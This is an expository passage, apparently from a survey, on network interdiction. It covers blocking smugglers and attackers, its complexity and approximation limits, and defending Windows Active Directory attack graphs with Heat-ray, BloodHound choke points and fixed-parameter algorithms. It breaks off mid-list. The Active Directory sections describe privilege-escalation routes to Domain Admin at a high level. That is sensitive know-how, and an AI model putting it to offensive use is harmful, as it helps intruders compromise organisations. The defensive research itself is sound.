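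For the border case, Morton, Pan and Saeger introduced "step inequalities" in 2007 to tighten the relaxation. Suppose a smuggler has three crossings with success rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the defender has one perfect detector. The best plan covers the 0.9 crossing and leaves 0.8. If the defender could split the detector, the ordinary constraints would put the smuggler's chance as low as 0.46. Write z for the smuggler's chance and x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the detectors at the three crossings. A step inequality for this smuggler is

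z ≥ 0.9 − 0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.5x₃.

Covering the best crossing lowers the smuggler's chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.8, covering the next one as well lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, and so on. The inequality that counts only these reductions, together with similar ones for subsets of the crossings, raises the bound from 0.46 to 0.6. Pan and Morton extended the idea in 2008 to smugglers who may pass several detectors.

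Nehme also studied detectors at the borders of both the origin and the destination country. The fast bound comes from assuming that the defender learns the scenario before placing the detectors. Each scenario is then easy to solve, and the average over scenarios is a lower bound for any real plan, because a real plan must use the same placement in every scenario. In the three-crossing example, a defender with two detectors who knew the scenario would always stop the smuggler, so the bound is 0, while the true value is 0.4. Nehme's search methods built on such bounds were still substantially faster than standard integer programming.

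A checkpoint's radiation detectors can be effective against one material and nearly useless against another. *Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics-based detection probability calculations* estimates their success rates by simulating how radiation passes through shielding and cargo. Towle and Luedtke's smaller program does not cover rates that change with both the attacker's start and destination, but they also give a method that can handle them by adding one route at a time.

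### Average length, average success and worst case

A defender facing several entry nodes can score a plan by the average length of the attacker's best routes, by the average success rate, or by the success rate from the attacker's best entry node. Suppose every hop succeeds with probability 0.95 and there are two equally likely entry nodes. Three plans leave routes of these lengths:

| Plan | Hops from each entry node | Average length | Average success | Worst-case success |
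|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 21 and 1 | 11 | 0.645 | 0.950 |
| Y | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Z | 30 and 9 | 19.5 | 0.422 | 0.630 |

Plan X gives the longer average route, but the attacker's chance of success is lower under plan Y by both measures. Plan X lengthens a route that was already long and leaves an attacker at the other entry node one hop from the target. Each extra hop multiplies the success rate by 0.95, so it lowers the rate by less when the rate is already low. Going from one hop to two lowers the success rate by 0.048, and going from 20 to 21 lowers it by 0.018. Average length counts both hops equally.

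Plan Z gives the attacker a lower average chance of success than Y, but a slightly higher chance if the attacker can choose the entry node. The average makes sense as a measure when the entry point depends on which employee falls for a phishing email, while the worst case makes sense when the attacker chooses it. Researchers studying Windows networks have used both measures.

Average length is also a poor measure when a plan cuts off an entry node altogether. If plan X also closed the 21-hop route, average success would fall only from 0.645 to 0.475. If it closed the one-hop route instead, average success would fall to 0.17. The average length would be infinite in both cases, so the two plans would tie by that measure. A solver that replaces infinity with a large penalty does no better, because the lengths of the routes that stay open then barely affect the average.

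The logarithm from the basic game turns the worst-case objective into a shortest-path problem, but not the average one. If the shortest paths from the two entry nodes have lengths L₁ and L₂, average success is

(e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂))/2,

and no choice of edge lengths makes this a single shortest path. Averaging the lengths themselves gives the geometric mean of the success rates, which for plan X is √(0.95 × 0.341) = 0.569 rather than 0.645. Towle and Luedtke add that even with a known start and destination, the logarithm gives finite delays only if a blocked edge keeps some chance of success. Pan and Morton's program keeps the probabilities as they are and has neither difficulty.

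### Blocks that may fail

A detector that sometimes misses fits easily into this model, because p′(e) already includes the chance of a miss. Bombing fits less easily, because a strike either destroys a bridge or doesn't, and the attacker can look at the bridge before choosing a route. In the small network, suppose the defender blocks M→T and N→T and each block fails half the time. An attacker who cannot tell which blocks have failed does best with E1→M→T and gets through with probability 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. An attacker who can tell takes E1→M→T if M→T is open and E2→N→T if only N→T is open, and gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.52.

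*Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) studies a defender whose attacks on a supply network have uncertain effects, and a shipper who reroutes after the damage. The defender minimises the expected maximum flow. Replacing each uncertain attack with its average effect gives the wrong answer. Suppose the only road to the front crosses two bridges, each able to carry 10 tons a day, and the defender attacks both with a 50% chance of success each. Supplies get through only if both attacks fail, so the expected flow is 2.5 tons a day. If each bridge instead lost half its capacity, the flow would be 5 tons a day.

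Averages do give limits on the true value, and the figure of 5 is an upper limit. The lower limit comes from leaving the bridges at full capacity and charging the shipper a fee for every ton that crosses an attacked bridge, equal to the chance that the attack succeeds. The fees at the two bridges add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 ton per ton shipped, so the shipper gains nothing and the limit is 0. The method then splits the possible outcomes into groups and recalculates both limits in each. Both limits are 0 if the attack on the nearer bridge succeeds and 5 if it fails. Each limit therefore averages 2.5 across the two groups, so one split gives the exact answer. On larger networks the method keeps splitting the group with the widest gap between its limits.

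Cormican (1995), in *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, tested this on a network of 100 nodes and 180 edges, 84 of which the planner could attack, again with a 50% chance of success. Planning three attacks optimally took 24 seconds, and planning six took almost 25 minutes. For three attacks, using averages gave a predicted flow of 165, while the true expected flow was 162.5, and one of the three targets differed from those in the best plan for attacks that always succeed. Cormican concludes that the error grows with the budget, but the evidence is a predicted flow of 180 for six attacks. That figure must be a mistake, because extra attacks can't raise the flow above the 165 predicted for three.

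With 84 possible targets there are 2⁸⁴ combinations of success and failure, too many to put into one program. Janjarassuk and Linderoth (2006), in *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, used a random sample of them. On their three smallest networks, the relaxation of the sampled program, which allows fractional blocks, usually gave a plan with only whole blocks. Even so, with 500 sampled combinations, two of the three networks took over twenty minutes on average to solve. For larger cases they divided the combinations among many computers. A plan fitted to a sample looks better on that sample than it really is, so they estimated its true value on fresh draws.

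### Attacks that are not routes

Many attacks on computer systems do not follow a single path. To start a machine from a disk, an intruder needs both a boot disk and physical access to the building, and an edge between two nodes can't represent a step with two requirements. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) therefore replaces the route with a plan. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost, and each goal has a value. The attacker chooses the plan with the greatest value after costs. The defender has no fixed budget, but can pay to remove actions and weighs that expense against the damage. The game is not zero-sum, because neither side cares about the other's expenses.

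The defender's problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each countermeasure removes just one action. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and probably harder than the NP-hard blocking problems on graphs.

The exact method works much like Israeli and Wood's decomposition but uses a planning program instead of the shortest-path calculation. Finding the attacker's best reply this way is slow, so Letchford and Vorobeychik mostly used SGPlan, a fast heuristic planner. A heuristic can overlook a good attack and make a weak defence look optimal, so an exact planner has to check the final answer.

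They tested the method on twenty problems from a 2006 planning competition, with 46 to 490 possible actions and up to 27 goals. With SGPlan, all but one took between 10 and 100 seconds. Finding the best attack on an undefended system often took far longer than finding the best defence, because the first countermeasures removed much of the planner's search space.

The greedy method starts from the attacker's current best plan. For each goal the plan reaches, it finds the cheapest set of actions whose removal would prevent that goal, then computes the attacker's new best plan. It keeps the most useful set if the benefit exceeds the cost, then repeats the process. Its defences were nearly as good as those of the exact method, and it used about a tenth of the memory on the larger problems. It was about ten times faster on small problems, but the exact method was faster on many of the larger ones.

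These good results may be partly due to the test problems, which come from a planning domain based on chemical reactions in cells, not from computer attacks. Greedy blocking can still fail here when two unrelated plans are equally good for the attacker, as it does on graphs when two separate routes tie.

Letchford and Vorobeychik also modelled a defender who is unsure which tools the attacker has. The master program then needs a reply from every type of attacker, and it ran out of memory on larger problems. Treating all the types as one gave nearly optimal defences on three of the four problems they could solve. If actions can fail but the attacker can repeat them without limit, the exact method needs no change, because an action that costs C per attempt and works with probability P costs C/P on average. For more general kinds of randomness, they had to list every possible state of the system,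 which took about twenty times as much memory even with 16 actions.

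## Since 2008: budgets per node, total budgets and approximation

Nearly every defender so far has had one budget for the whole network. But blocking resources are often tied to one place. Each border crossing has its own officers, and each department in a large company may audit its own computers, so spare effort in one place can't be used in another. Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues found in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* (2007) that the defender's problem is about as easy as finding a shortest path when each node has its own budget, but hard to solve even approximately when there is one total budget.

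### An allowance at every node

Suppose the defender may block up to k(v) of the edges leaving each node v, and cannot move unused blocks to other nodes. Take a node A with three outgoing edges: one of length 3 to the target, one of length 1 to B, which is 4 from the target, and one of length 2 to C, which is 7 from the target. The attacker's options at A have lengths 3, 5 and 9. If the defender may block one edge at A, it should block the one to the target, which raises A's distance to 5. Two blocks would raise it to 9, and three would leave the attacker stuck at A.

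The distances of B and C must already include the effect of the blocks there. An extension of Dijkstra's algorithm gets the order right by working back from the target:

1. Give the target distance 0 and make it final. Every other node starts at infinity.
2. When a node u becomes final, every edge from a node v to u gives v a new option. Its length is the edge's length plus u's distance.
3. Set v's provisional distance to the option that comes next after its k(v) shortest ones. If v has no more than k(v) options so far, leave it at infinity.
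4. Make the node with the smallest provisional distance final and go back to step 2. Stop when every remaining node is at infinity.

In the example, A first has an option of length 3 directly to the target, but the block at A cancels it and A stays at infinity. B becomes final at 4, which creates an option of length 5 for A, so A becomes final at 5, before C does at 7. As in Dijkstra's original algorithm, routes through nodes that become final later can't be shorter, so the option through C doesn't matter.

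When no blocks are allowed, this is the ordinary algorithm, and with blocks it takes little longer. It also handles rules more complicated than a limit on the number of blocks. For example, the officers at a junction might be able to close either the main road or both side roads. The defender blocks the options in order of length, starting with the shortest, until the rule forbids the next one. This works for any rule that permits every subset of a permitted set of blocks.

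### Why the shortest options are the right ones

The first half of the proof shows that no plan can do better than the algorithm's. The defender can block at most k(A) options at A, so at least one of the k(A) + 1 shortest stays open. The distance already assigned to the node it leads to is the greatest that the defender can enforce from there. The attacker therefore always has a route from A no longer than the distance the algorithm gives A.

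Second, the defender can reach this limit at every node at once, because blocks at one node don't use up another node's budget. A single plan is therefore optimal wherever the attacker starts. If the lengths are −ln p, this plan minimizes the attacker's success rate from every entry node, so it is optimal for both the average-entry and worst-case objectives.

This depends on having a single target and on limiting the edges that leave each node. Khachiyan and colleagues give the example of a start node with one edge to each of two targets. With a single block, the defender can protect only one target. The same conflict arises if the limit applies to edges entering a node. If E1 and E2 each have an edge into T and the defender may block only one of those edges, the best block depends on where the attacker enters.

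### One budget for the whole network

Suppose an attacker starts at S and can go to A or B, each at distance 1, by roads that the defender cannot block. Two roads lead from A to the target, with lengths 1 and 6, and two lead from B, with lengths 2 and 5. If the defender can block one road at A and another at B, the distances to the target become 6 from A and 5 from B, and the attacker travels 6 from S. If the defender can block only one road in total, the best choice is the short road at A, and the attacker goes through B and travels 3.

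Under a total budget, the first half of the proof still holds, but the second fails. The second half needs the greatest enforceable distance at every node at the same time, and a block used to lengthen the route through A is no longer available for B. The value of a block at one node also depends on how many blocks the other nodes have received.

Part of the rule still holds, though. There is always an optimal plan that blocks the shortest options at each node it touches, because every plan divides the total budget among the nodes, and the extended algorithm finds the best plan for any fixed division. Which options are shortest depends on the blocks further along, so the defender can't read them off the original map. The hard part is choosing the division, since even five blocks can be divided among 100 nodes in about 92 million ways.

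### How far short a fast method can fall

The 1995 hardness proof did not rule out good approximations. In its network, the defender could raise the shortest path's length either to n or only to n − 1, and for large n a method that always came within 1% of the best length could not distinguish the two cases. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that guaranteeing more than half of the best achievable length is also NP-hard.

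Their proof also starts from vertex cover, the task of choosing k towns that touch every line on a railway map. It is NP-hard even if the towns fall into three groups and no line joins two towns of the same group. The network for such a map looks like this:

1. A main road runs from the entry node through three junctions, J1, J2 and J3, to the target. The stretches J1→J2 and J2→J3 have length 1, and every other edge in the network has length 0.
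2. Each town has a gate, an edge that the defender can block. An edge leads from the junction with the number of the town's group to the front of the gate, and another leads from the back of the gate to the same junction.
3. Each railway line becomes an edge from the back of one town's gate to the front of the other's, running from the lower-numbered group to the higher.

The main road has length 2. An attacker who follows a railway line skips at least one of the road's two long stretches, but must pass the gates of both towns the line joins. If k towns cover the map, blocking their gates closes every shortcut and the shortest path has length 2. If no k towns cover it, some line always has both gates open and the shortest path has length at most 1. A fast method that guaranteed more than half the best length would therefore distinguish the two cases.

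The limit is more severe for success rates. Give the two long stretches a success rate of 0.001 each and every other edge a success rate of 1. The best plan limits the attacker's success rate to one in a million if k towns cover the map, and to no less than one in a thousand otherwise. Lowering the rates on the two stretches makes this gap as large as we like. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a success rate within any fixed multiple of the best.

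A defender might instead ask how few blocks will raise the shortest path to a given length. Khachiyan and colleagues translated the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest towns such that every road has a chosen town at one end, into this blocking problem. The smallest number of blocks equals the smallest number of towns, so any limit on approximating vertex cover also applies to blocking. The best limit known at the time was a factor of about 1.36. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that vertex cover is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 2 (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), which raises the limit for blocking to 2 as well.

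Khachiyan and colleagues also showed that even a method allowed up to 3% more blocks than the best plan can't guarantee a shortest route more than half as long as the one that plan leaves the attacker.

### No constant factor

Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, replaced these fixed factors with ones that grow without limit. Suppose that in a directed network with edges of length 1, the best plan with k blocks raises the shortest path to length l. A fast method that also uses k blocks can't guarantee a length of more than a constant times √l. One that always reaches l may need more blocks than the best plan by a factor proportional to l. No fast method can stay within a constant factor of the best plan on both the length and the number of blocks. In undirected networks the limits are somewhat weaker, at l^(2/3) for the length and a factor of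 √l for the blocks.

A crude method comes close to the limit on blocks in directed networks. It finds any open route shorter than l, blocks all of its edges, and repeats until no such route is left. The routes it finds share no edges, and the best plan must block at least one edge of each. A route shorter than l has at most l − 1 edges, so the method uses at most l − 1 times as many blocks as necessary. It blocks whole routes where one well-chosen edge would do, but by Lee's result no fast method can beat it by more than a constant factor for every l.

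The proof starts from networks where fractional blocking needs far less budget than blocking whole nodes. If every route the defender wants to close passes through at least r nodes, blocking 1/r of each node counts as closing them all. Lee replaces each node with many copies, each labelled with a list of numbers from 0 to r − 1. An edge joins copies of neighbouring nodes only if every number in the list rises by one, with r − 1 going back to 0. The defender can now pick one position in the list and block every copy that has a 0 there. Any route through r nodes must hit one of these copies, so the plan closes every route, and it uses no more budget than the fractional one. Lee ties the choice of position to a puzzle called a unique game, so that low-budget plans exist only if the puzzle has a nearly perfect answer.

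A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of unknowns, in which the value of one unknown fixes the value of the other. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some answer meets nearly all the constraints from games where no answer meets more than a tiny fraction. Lee's limits on blocking depended on this Unique Games Conjecture until the OpenAI model proved it in September 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a formalization of the full statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

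*Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* (2013) proves that finding the best blocking plan for directed shortest paths stays NP-hard even when roads cross only at junctions, a restriction that makes Wollmer's flow problem easy.

### Small budgets, short routes and tree-like networks

All these limits concern the worst network of a given size. An exact method can still be fast on large networks if some other quantity is small. Trying every set of b edges out of m takes about m^b attempts, so each extra block multiplies the work by about m. In a fixed-parameter algorithm, the small quantities may multiply the running time by a large factor, but that factor doesn't grow with the network.

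The standard problem for studying such algorithms is the bounded-length cut, which asks whether b blocks can close every route of at most h hops. In *Paths of Bounded Length and Their Cuts* (2011), Golovach and Thilikos showed that it has a fixed-parameter algorithm when b and h are both small. A simple version of the search goes like this:

1. Find a route with the fewest hops. If it has more than h, the current blocks are enough.
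2. Otherwise, the defender must block at least one of its edges. Try each of them in turn, with one block less to spend.
3. If no blocks are left and a short route is still open, abandon this branch.

The search branches at most h ways at each step and goes at most b steps deep. With three blocks and routes of up to five hops, it needs at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 shortest-path calculations, however large the network. By comparison, a network with 10,000 edges has about 167 billion sets of three edges.

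In undirected networks, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed hop limit h of 4 or more, although Lee cites a fast exact method for routes of up to three hops. Golovach and Thilikos also gave evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists when the budget alone is the parameter.

Dvořák and Knop, in *Parameterized Complexity of Length-Bounded Cuts and Multicuts* (2018), dropped the condition on the budget. Their algorithm needs a small h and a small treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid has a treewidth equal to its number of rows. In a network of small treewidth, small groups of nodes separate one part from the next, so the algorithm can process the parts one by one. For each group, it stores the fewest blocks that produce each possible set of distances between the group's nodes, counting all distances above h as equal.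 With h = 5 and a group of three nodes in an undirected network, there are three distances with six possible values each, so there are at most 216 combinations.

The number of combinations rises steeply with treewidth. *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates* (2026) gives the running time as the number of nodes times h raised to a power that grows with the square of the treewidth. The method works well on networks that branch like trees but poorly on city grids.

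A third approach is to study how the problem's difficulty depends on how much longer the defender wants to make the shortest route. To lengthen it by one hop, the defender needs only a minimum cut among the edges on shortest routes. Bazgan and colleagues, in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* (2018), found that lengthening it by at least two hops is much harder. The defender must then also close the routes that are one hop longer, but the edges of those routes combine into even longer routes that are harmless. An ordinary cut would close those too and waste blocks.

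*Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates* gives a fixed-parameter algorithm for when this extra length and the treewidth are both small. If the shortest route has 40 hops and the defender wants to close every route of up to 42 hops, the extra length is only 2, while Dvořák and Knop's method must track distances up to 42.

### When one block makes another more valuable

When none of these quantities is small, greedy blocking is the obvious fallback. Whether it has any guarantee depends on how blocks affect each other. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026) studied this in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* for blocks that lengthen an edge by a fixed amount.

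The gain from a block is the length it adds to the attacker's shortest path, given the blocks already in place. If gains never grow as the defender adds other blocks, the shortest-path length is submodular. If they never shrink, it is supermodular. In the two networks below, blocking an edge adds 2 to its length. The first has an unblockable detour of length 4 and a road made of two blockable edges, each of length 1. The second has two separate roads of length 2, and the defender blocks one edge on each.

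| Blocks placed | One road and a detour | Two separate roads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

On the single road, a second block gains the defender nothing, because after the first, the detour is already at least as good for the attacker. With two roads, the defender must block both to gain anything.

Zhou and colleagues found a test that uses only the layout of the network. It compares the directions of two blockable edges around every loop that contains both, where a loop may run against the direction of travel on some edges. If both edges always point the same way round, as on the single road, blocking one never makes blocking the other more valuable. If they always point opposite ways, as on the two roads, blocking one never makes blocking the other less valuable. The length of the shortest route is submodular for every choice of edge lengths, start and target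 exactly when all pairs of blockable edges point the same way round in every loop they share, and supermodular exactly when they all point opposite ways. Checking this takes a number of linear programs that grows with the square of the number of blockable edges.

The small network with entry nodes E1 and E2 fails both tests if the defender can block every edge, because E1→M and M→T point the same way around a cycle, while M→T and N→T point opposite ways. Any network with a choice of routes, each with several blockable edges, contains both kinds of pair.

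If the length is submodular, meaning that a block adds no more length after other blocks are in place than it would before, greedy blocking achieves at least 63% of the best improvement possible with b blocks. At each step, adding all b blocks of the best plan would close the gap between the current length and the best length. By submodularity, at least one of those blocks would close at least 1/b of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After b steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the original, which is less than 37%. The same 63% guarantee holds for the reduction in the attacker's success rate, because each extra unit of length lowers e^(−L) by less than the one before.

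The argument breaks down when a block can gain more after other blocks are in place, since each block in the best plan may then gain nothing on its own. Suppose the attacker must cross a bridge and then take one of two separate roads. The bridge and the roads each have length 1, a block on the bridge adds 1, and a block on either road adds 100. With two blocks, the greedy defender starts with the bridge, because blocking one road gains nothing while the other is open. The second block then gains nothing anywhere, and the attacker travels 3. Blocking both roads would have made the attacker travel 102. Longer delays on the roads can make the greedy plan's share of the best possible improvement as small as we like, so the greedy plan can't guarantee any fixed percentage of that improvement on all networks.

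Knowing the actual lengths allows a less strict test. Zhou and colleagues give one for series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If the defender can block some edge of the current shortest path, the shortest-path length is submodular exactly when every blockable edge off that path is redundant, meaning the attacker would do equally well without it under any blocking plan. In such a network, the defender can safely spend the whole budget on the current shortest path and choose the edges greedily.

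These properties also speed up exact solvers. With submodular lengths, for example, the gain from adding several blocks together is at most the sum of their separate gains, and a solver can use this bound as a constraint. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on the cost of delivering supplies rather than on shortest paths, using real road networks and an opponent who could repair some of the damage. Before repairs, this cost is always supermodular. Their method found provably optimal plans for a network of 7,388 nodes in under 300 seconds, while a leading general-purpose solver reached its one-hour limit on a network of 1,603 nodes.

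## 2009 to 2022: Windows account networks and a random entry point

Since 2009, researchers have studied how to protect the networks of accounts, computers and access rights in organisations that use Windows. Many of these networks are enough like trees that exact blocking plans can be computed.

### Accounts, computers and groups

Active Directory is the Microsoft service that organisations use to manage accounts and access rights in a Windows network. Its records supply the graph of accounts, computers and security groups that the basic game used as an example. A security group is a list of accounts that share the same rights. BloodHound includes three types of edge by default:

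| Edge type | Runs from | Runs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemberOf | account | group | the account belongs to the group |
| AdminTo | account or group | computer | the account or group administers the computer |
| HasSession | computer | account | the account has a login session on the computer |

A HasSession edge runs from a computer to an account logged in on it, because whoever controls the computer can act as that account. Other edge types include CanRDP (remote desktop access), ForceChangePassword (the right to reset another account's password), and GenericAll (full control).

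The target is Domain Admin, the highest level of privilege in the network. A route to it might start at an office worker's account that belongs to a support group. The group administers a file server, an administrator has a session on that server, and the administrator's account belongs to the Domain Admins. This route has four hops, none of which looks alarming by itself.

Microsoft recommends sorting accounts and machines into tiers, with the most powerful ones in Tier 0. Accounts in a lower tier should not control anything in a higher one, and administrators from a higher tier should not log in to lower-tier machines. If everyone obeyed these rules, no route would lead from an ordinary account to Domain Admin. But routes appear when people change jobs and keep their old rights, or when an administrator logs in to a workstation to fix something. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven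 Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one route into Tier 0.

### Heat-ray

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, measured the problem in one large organisation. Their graph covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges, most of them group memberships. They sampled 1,000 computers at random and found that an intruder starting from any one of 981 of them could take over more than 1,000 others. They called this an identity snowball attack.

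The count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so Dunagan and colleagues also tried the assumption most favourable to the defender, that an intruder could use each login only at the moment it happened and that it never recurred. In the median case, the intruder could still reach over 700 computers within a day.

Heat-ray, their system for reducing the danger, has no single target, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be unacceptable. It looks instead for a sparsest cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. Each edge e has a cost c(e), and a linear program gives it a distance d(e) that is zero or more. The aim is to minimise

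(sum of c(e)·d(e) over all edges) / (sum of the distances between all pairs of computers),

where the distance between two computers is the length of the shortest path under d. Large distances on a few cheap edges that many pairs depend on make this ratio small.

An exact solution would take far too long on millions of edges. Heat-ray samples up to 1,000 starting points, runs Dijkstra's algorithm over a limited area around each, and counts the shortest paths that cross each edge. It uses that count as the benefit of removing the edge. One run takes just under a minute.

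Many of the edges with the greatest benefit are ones that people need for their work, and nobody can label millions of edges by hand. Heat-ray learns from decisions instead:

1. The program lists 900 edges or groups of edges to remove.
2. The administrator marks some for removal and some to keep.
3. For a kept edge, the cost must be greater than the benefit. For a removed edge, it must be smaller.
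4. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data, fits a cost formula to these decisions. The formula uses 12 features of an edge, such as how many accounts point to its start node.
5. The formula gives every edge a new cost, and the next round begins.

The first round led to only 78 changes, such as withdrawing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members, and cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 remained. By then Heat-ray had made 9,000 proposals, and Dunagan and colleagues had accepted 1,745 of them, using rules they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. The exercise took less than three hours. Carrying out the changes would take longer, since someone has to check each one with the people it affects.

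Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of proposals. One rule ranked groups by the number of members times the number of computers they administer, and withdrew the administrator rights of the top groups. This left more than 500 dangerous starting points. Limiting every powerful account to logging in on one computer left more than 776, and the two rules together left more than 240. Both rules use only a node's immediate neighbours, while Heat-ray counts routes across a wider part of the network. Learning the costs mattered less at first, when the best edges to remove were obvious. Between the third and eighth rounds, a version with equal costs for all edges left 21.4% more dangerous starting points on average than the version with learned costs.

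### BloodHound and choke points

BloodHound, which Heat-ray inspired, shows the same kind of graph to both attackers and defenders. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the route with the fewest hops from the attacker's entry node to Domain Admin, according to *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022). Before BloodHound, intruders had to explore a network without such a graph.

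Knowing a shortest route does little to help a defender decide what to fix, since there may be thousands of others. SpecterOps, the company that develops BloodHound, sells an enterprise version that ranks edges instead. Every edge from outside into Tier 0 is a choke point, which SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* compares to the driveway of a house because everyone outside has to come through it. A choke point's exposure is the percentage of accounts and computers that can reach Tier 0 through it.

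In the company's patent, *System and Method for Continuous Collection, Analysis and Reporting of Attack Paths*, Robbins, Vazarkar and Hopper (2022) explain the idea with a map of Manhattan. Nobody can guard every road in the United States that might lead an attacker there, but only a few bridges and tunnels reach the island. The inventors propose first securing the one that serves the most people, the Lincoln Tunnel, which they reckon connects Manhattan with 99% of the country. For a graph, *Practical Graph Optimisation* scores an edge from u to v, where v can reach Tier 0, by the number of nodes that can reach u.

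Kohler (2022), in *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, illustrates why the count has to include indirect access. Riley, a help desk worker, owns a server that later becomes a domain controller, one of the machines that run Active Directory. Counting direct access alone, one person has too much. But everyone else on the help desk can reset Riley's password, and Riley's account has recently logged in on every workstation in the company, so most of the organisation has a route to the domain controller through that one ownership edge.

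Administrators work down the list from highest to lowest exposure. SpecterOps lets them accept a risk temporarily if they cannot remove the edge. The ranking is very useful and takes little effort, but it counts the people who can use an edge and not the other routes open to them. Kohler describes choke points with exposures of 93%, 41% and 10%. Closing the one at 93% still leaves at least 41% of users with a route to Tier 0, so it can't remove 93% of the danger.

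In the small network with entry nodes E1 and E2, three nodes, including N, can use N→T and two can use M→T, so N→T ranks first. As the basic game showed, N→T is the best single edge to block if the entry node is random, but blocking it achieves nothing if the attacker chooses the entry node.

### A random entry node and a fixed budget

Guo and colleagues turned the defender's task into an interdiction problem with a budget in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. The game has these rules:

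1. The defender blocks at most b of the blockable edges.
2. Chance picks one of s entry nodes, each with equal probability. They stand for the employees who might fall for a phishing email, such as those whose addresses are on the organisation's website.
3. The attacker sees the blocks and takes the route with the fewest hops to Domain Admin.
4. A route of x hops succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ. If no route is left, the attack fails.

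The defender minimises the average success rate,

(1/s) × sum over the entry nodes of 0.95^(number of hops on the shortest open route).

The abstract gives the aim as maximising the attacker's expected path length, but the formula, the algorithms and the tests all use the success rate. As the comparison of objectives showed, the two can favour different plans. The algorithms also work with other decreasing functions of the number of hops in place of 0.95ˣ, including one that gives every open route the same value, in which case the defender cuts off as many entry nodes as possible.

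When each hop succeeds with probability 0.95, the answer is often much the same. Lengthening a route from three hops to six lowers its success rate only from 0.857 to 0.735, while closing it lowers the rate to zero. Since routes in these networks are short, a good plan mostly has to cut off entry nodes.

### Greedy blocking on a tree and beyond

Organisations usually lay out Active Directory along their organisation chart, with separate branches for departments such as marketing and human resources. Exceptions, such as a computer in one department that needs data from another, add a few extra edges. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a tree with exceptions.

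Greedy blocking is optimal if the graph is exactly a tree with every edge leading towards the target. Every node then has one outgoing edge, so every entry node has one route. Some blockable edges have no other blockable edge between them and the target. Any blockable edge further back cuts off only entry nodes that one of these edges also cuts off. No two of these edges cut off the same entry node, so their gains add up. The best plan therefore blocks the b edges with the largest gains, which are the edges the greedy method picks.

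It goes wrong when two edges can substitute for each other. In an example from Guo and colleagues, three entry nodes all lead to a node G, which has one edge to a node C1 and another to a node C2. C1 and C2 each have an edge to the target that the defender cannot block. G could be a group that administers two servers, each with a Domain Admin logged in. Every route has three hops, and the defender has two blocks.

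Blocking G→C1 alone does not lower the attacker's average success rate, because the attacker goes through C2. The greedy method therefore blocks the edge from one entry node to G, which lowers the rate from 0.857 to 0.572. It then blocks the edge from a second entry node to G, which lowers the rate to 0.286. The third entry node can still reach the target. Blocking G→C1 and G→C2 instead would have cut off all three entry nodes.

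The choke-point score ranks the right edges first in this case. Four nodes, counting G, can use G→C1 and G→C2, and only one can use each edge into G, so the two edges out of G rank highest among those the defender can block. But if G administered three servers instead of two, the score would rank all three edges out of G highest. A defender with two blocks would close two of them, and every entry node would still have a route. The greedy method would still cut off two of the three entry nodes, which is the best possible result with three servers.

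### Short routes and a small budget are not enough

Golovach and Thilikos's algorithm is fast when the budget is small and the routes are short, but it handles only one entry node. Guo and colleagues proved that with many entry nodes, a small budget and short routes are not enough for a fast algorithm, even if no route has more than three hops.

The proof starts from the same railway-map problem as the one for smugglers at border crossings, which is to find b towns that are all directly joined to each other. This is the clique problem. The proof turns the map into an attack graph:

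1. Each railway line becomes an entry node.
2. Each town becomes a gate, a blockable edge whose far end has an unblockable edge to the target.
3. Each entry node has unblockable edges to the gates of the two towns that its line joins.

Every route has three hops. As at the border crossings, the defender must block both gates to stop an attacker. This means b blocks can cut off at most b(b − 1)/2 entry nodes, and they reach that maximum only if the b towns are all joined to each other.

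In an example with four towns, joined by lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, the defender has three blocks. Blocking the gates of towns 1, 2 and 3 cuts off three of the four entry nodes and leaves the attacker an average success rate of 0.214. Blocking the gates of towns 1, 3 and 4 cuts off two and leaves a rate of 0.429. The greedy method has no basis for choosing its first block, because no single block cuts off any entry node.

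Clique is W[1]-hard with respect to b, which is strong evidence that it has no fixed-parameter algorithm in b alone. The translation keeps b unchanged, so the same holds for the blocking problem. But the number of entry nodes grows with the number of lines on the map, so an algorithm may still be fast when there are few entry nodes.

### Branching on one shortest path

The first algorithm of Guo and colleagues extends Golovach and Thilikos's search to a small number of entry nodes. It picks an entry node and one of its shortest routes, then tries every option:

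- block one of the blockable edges on that route, which uses one unit of budget, or
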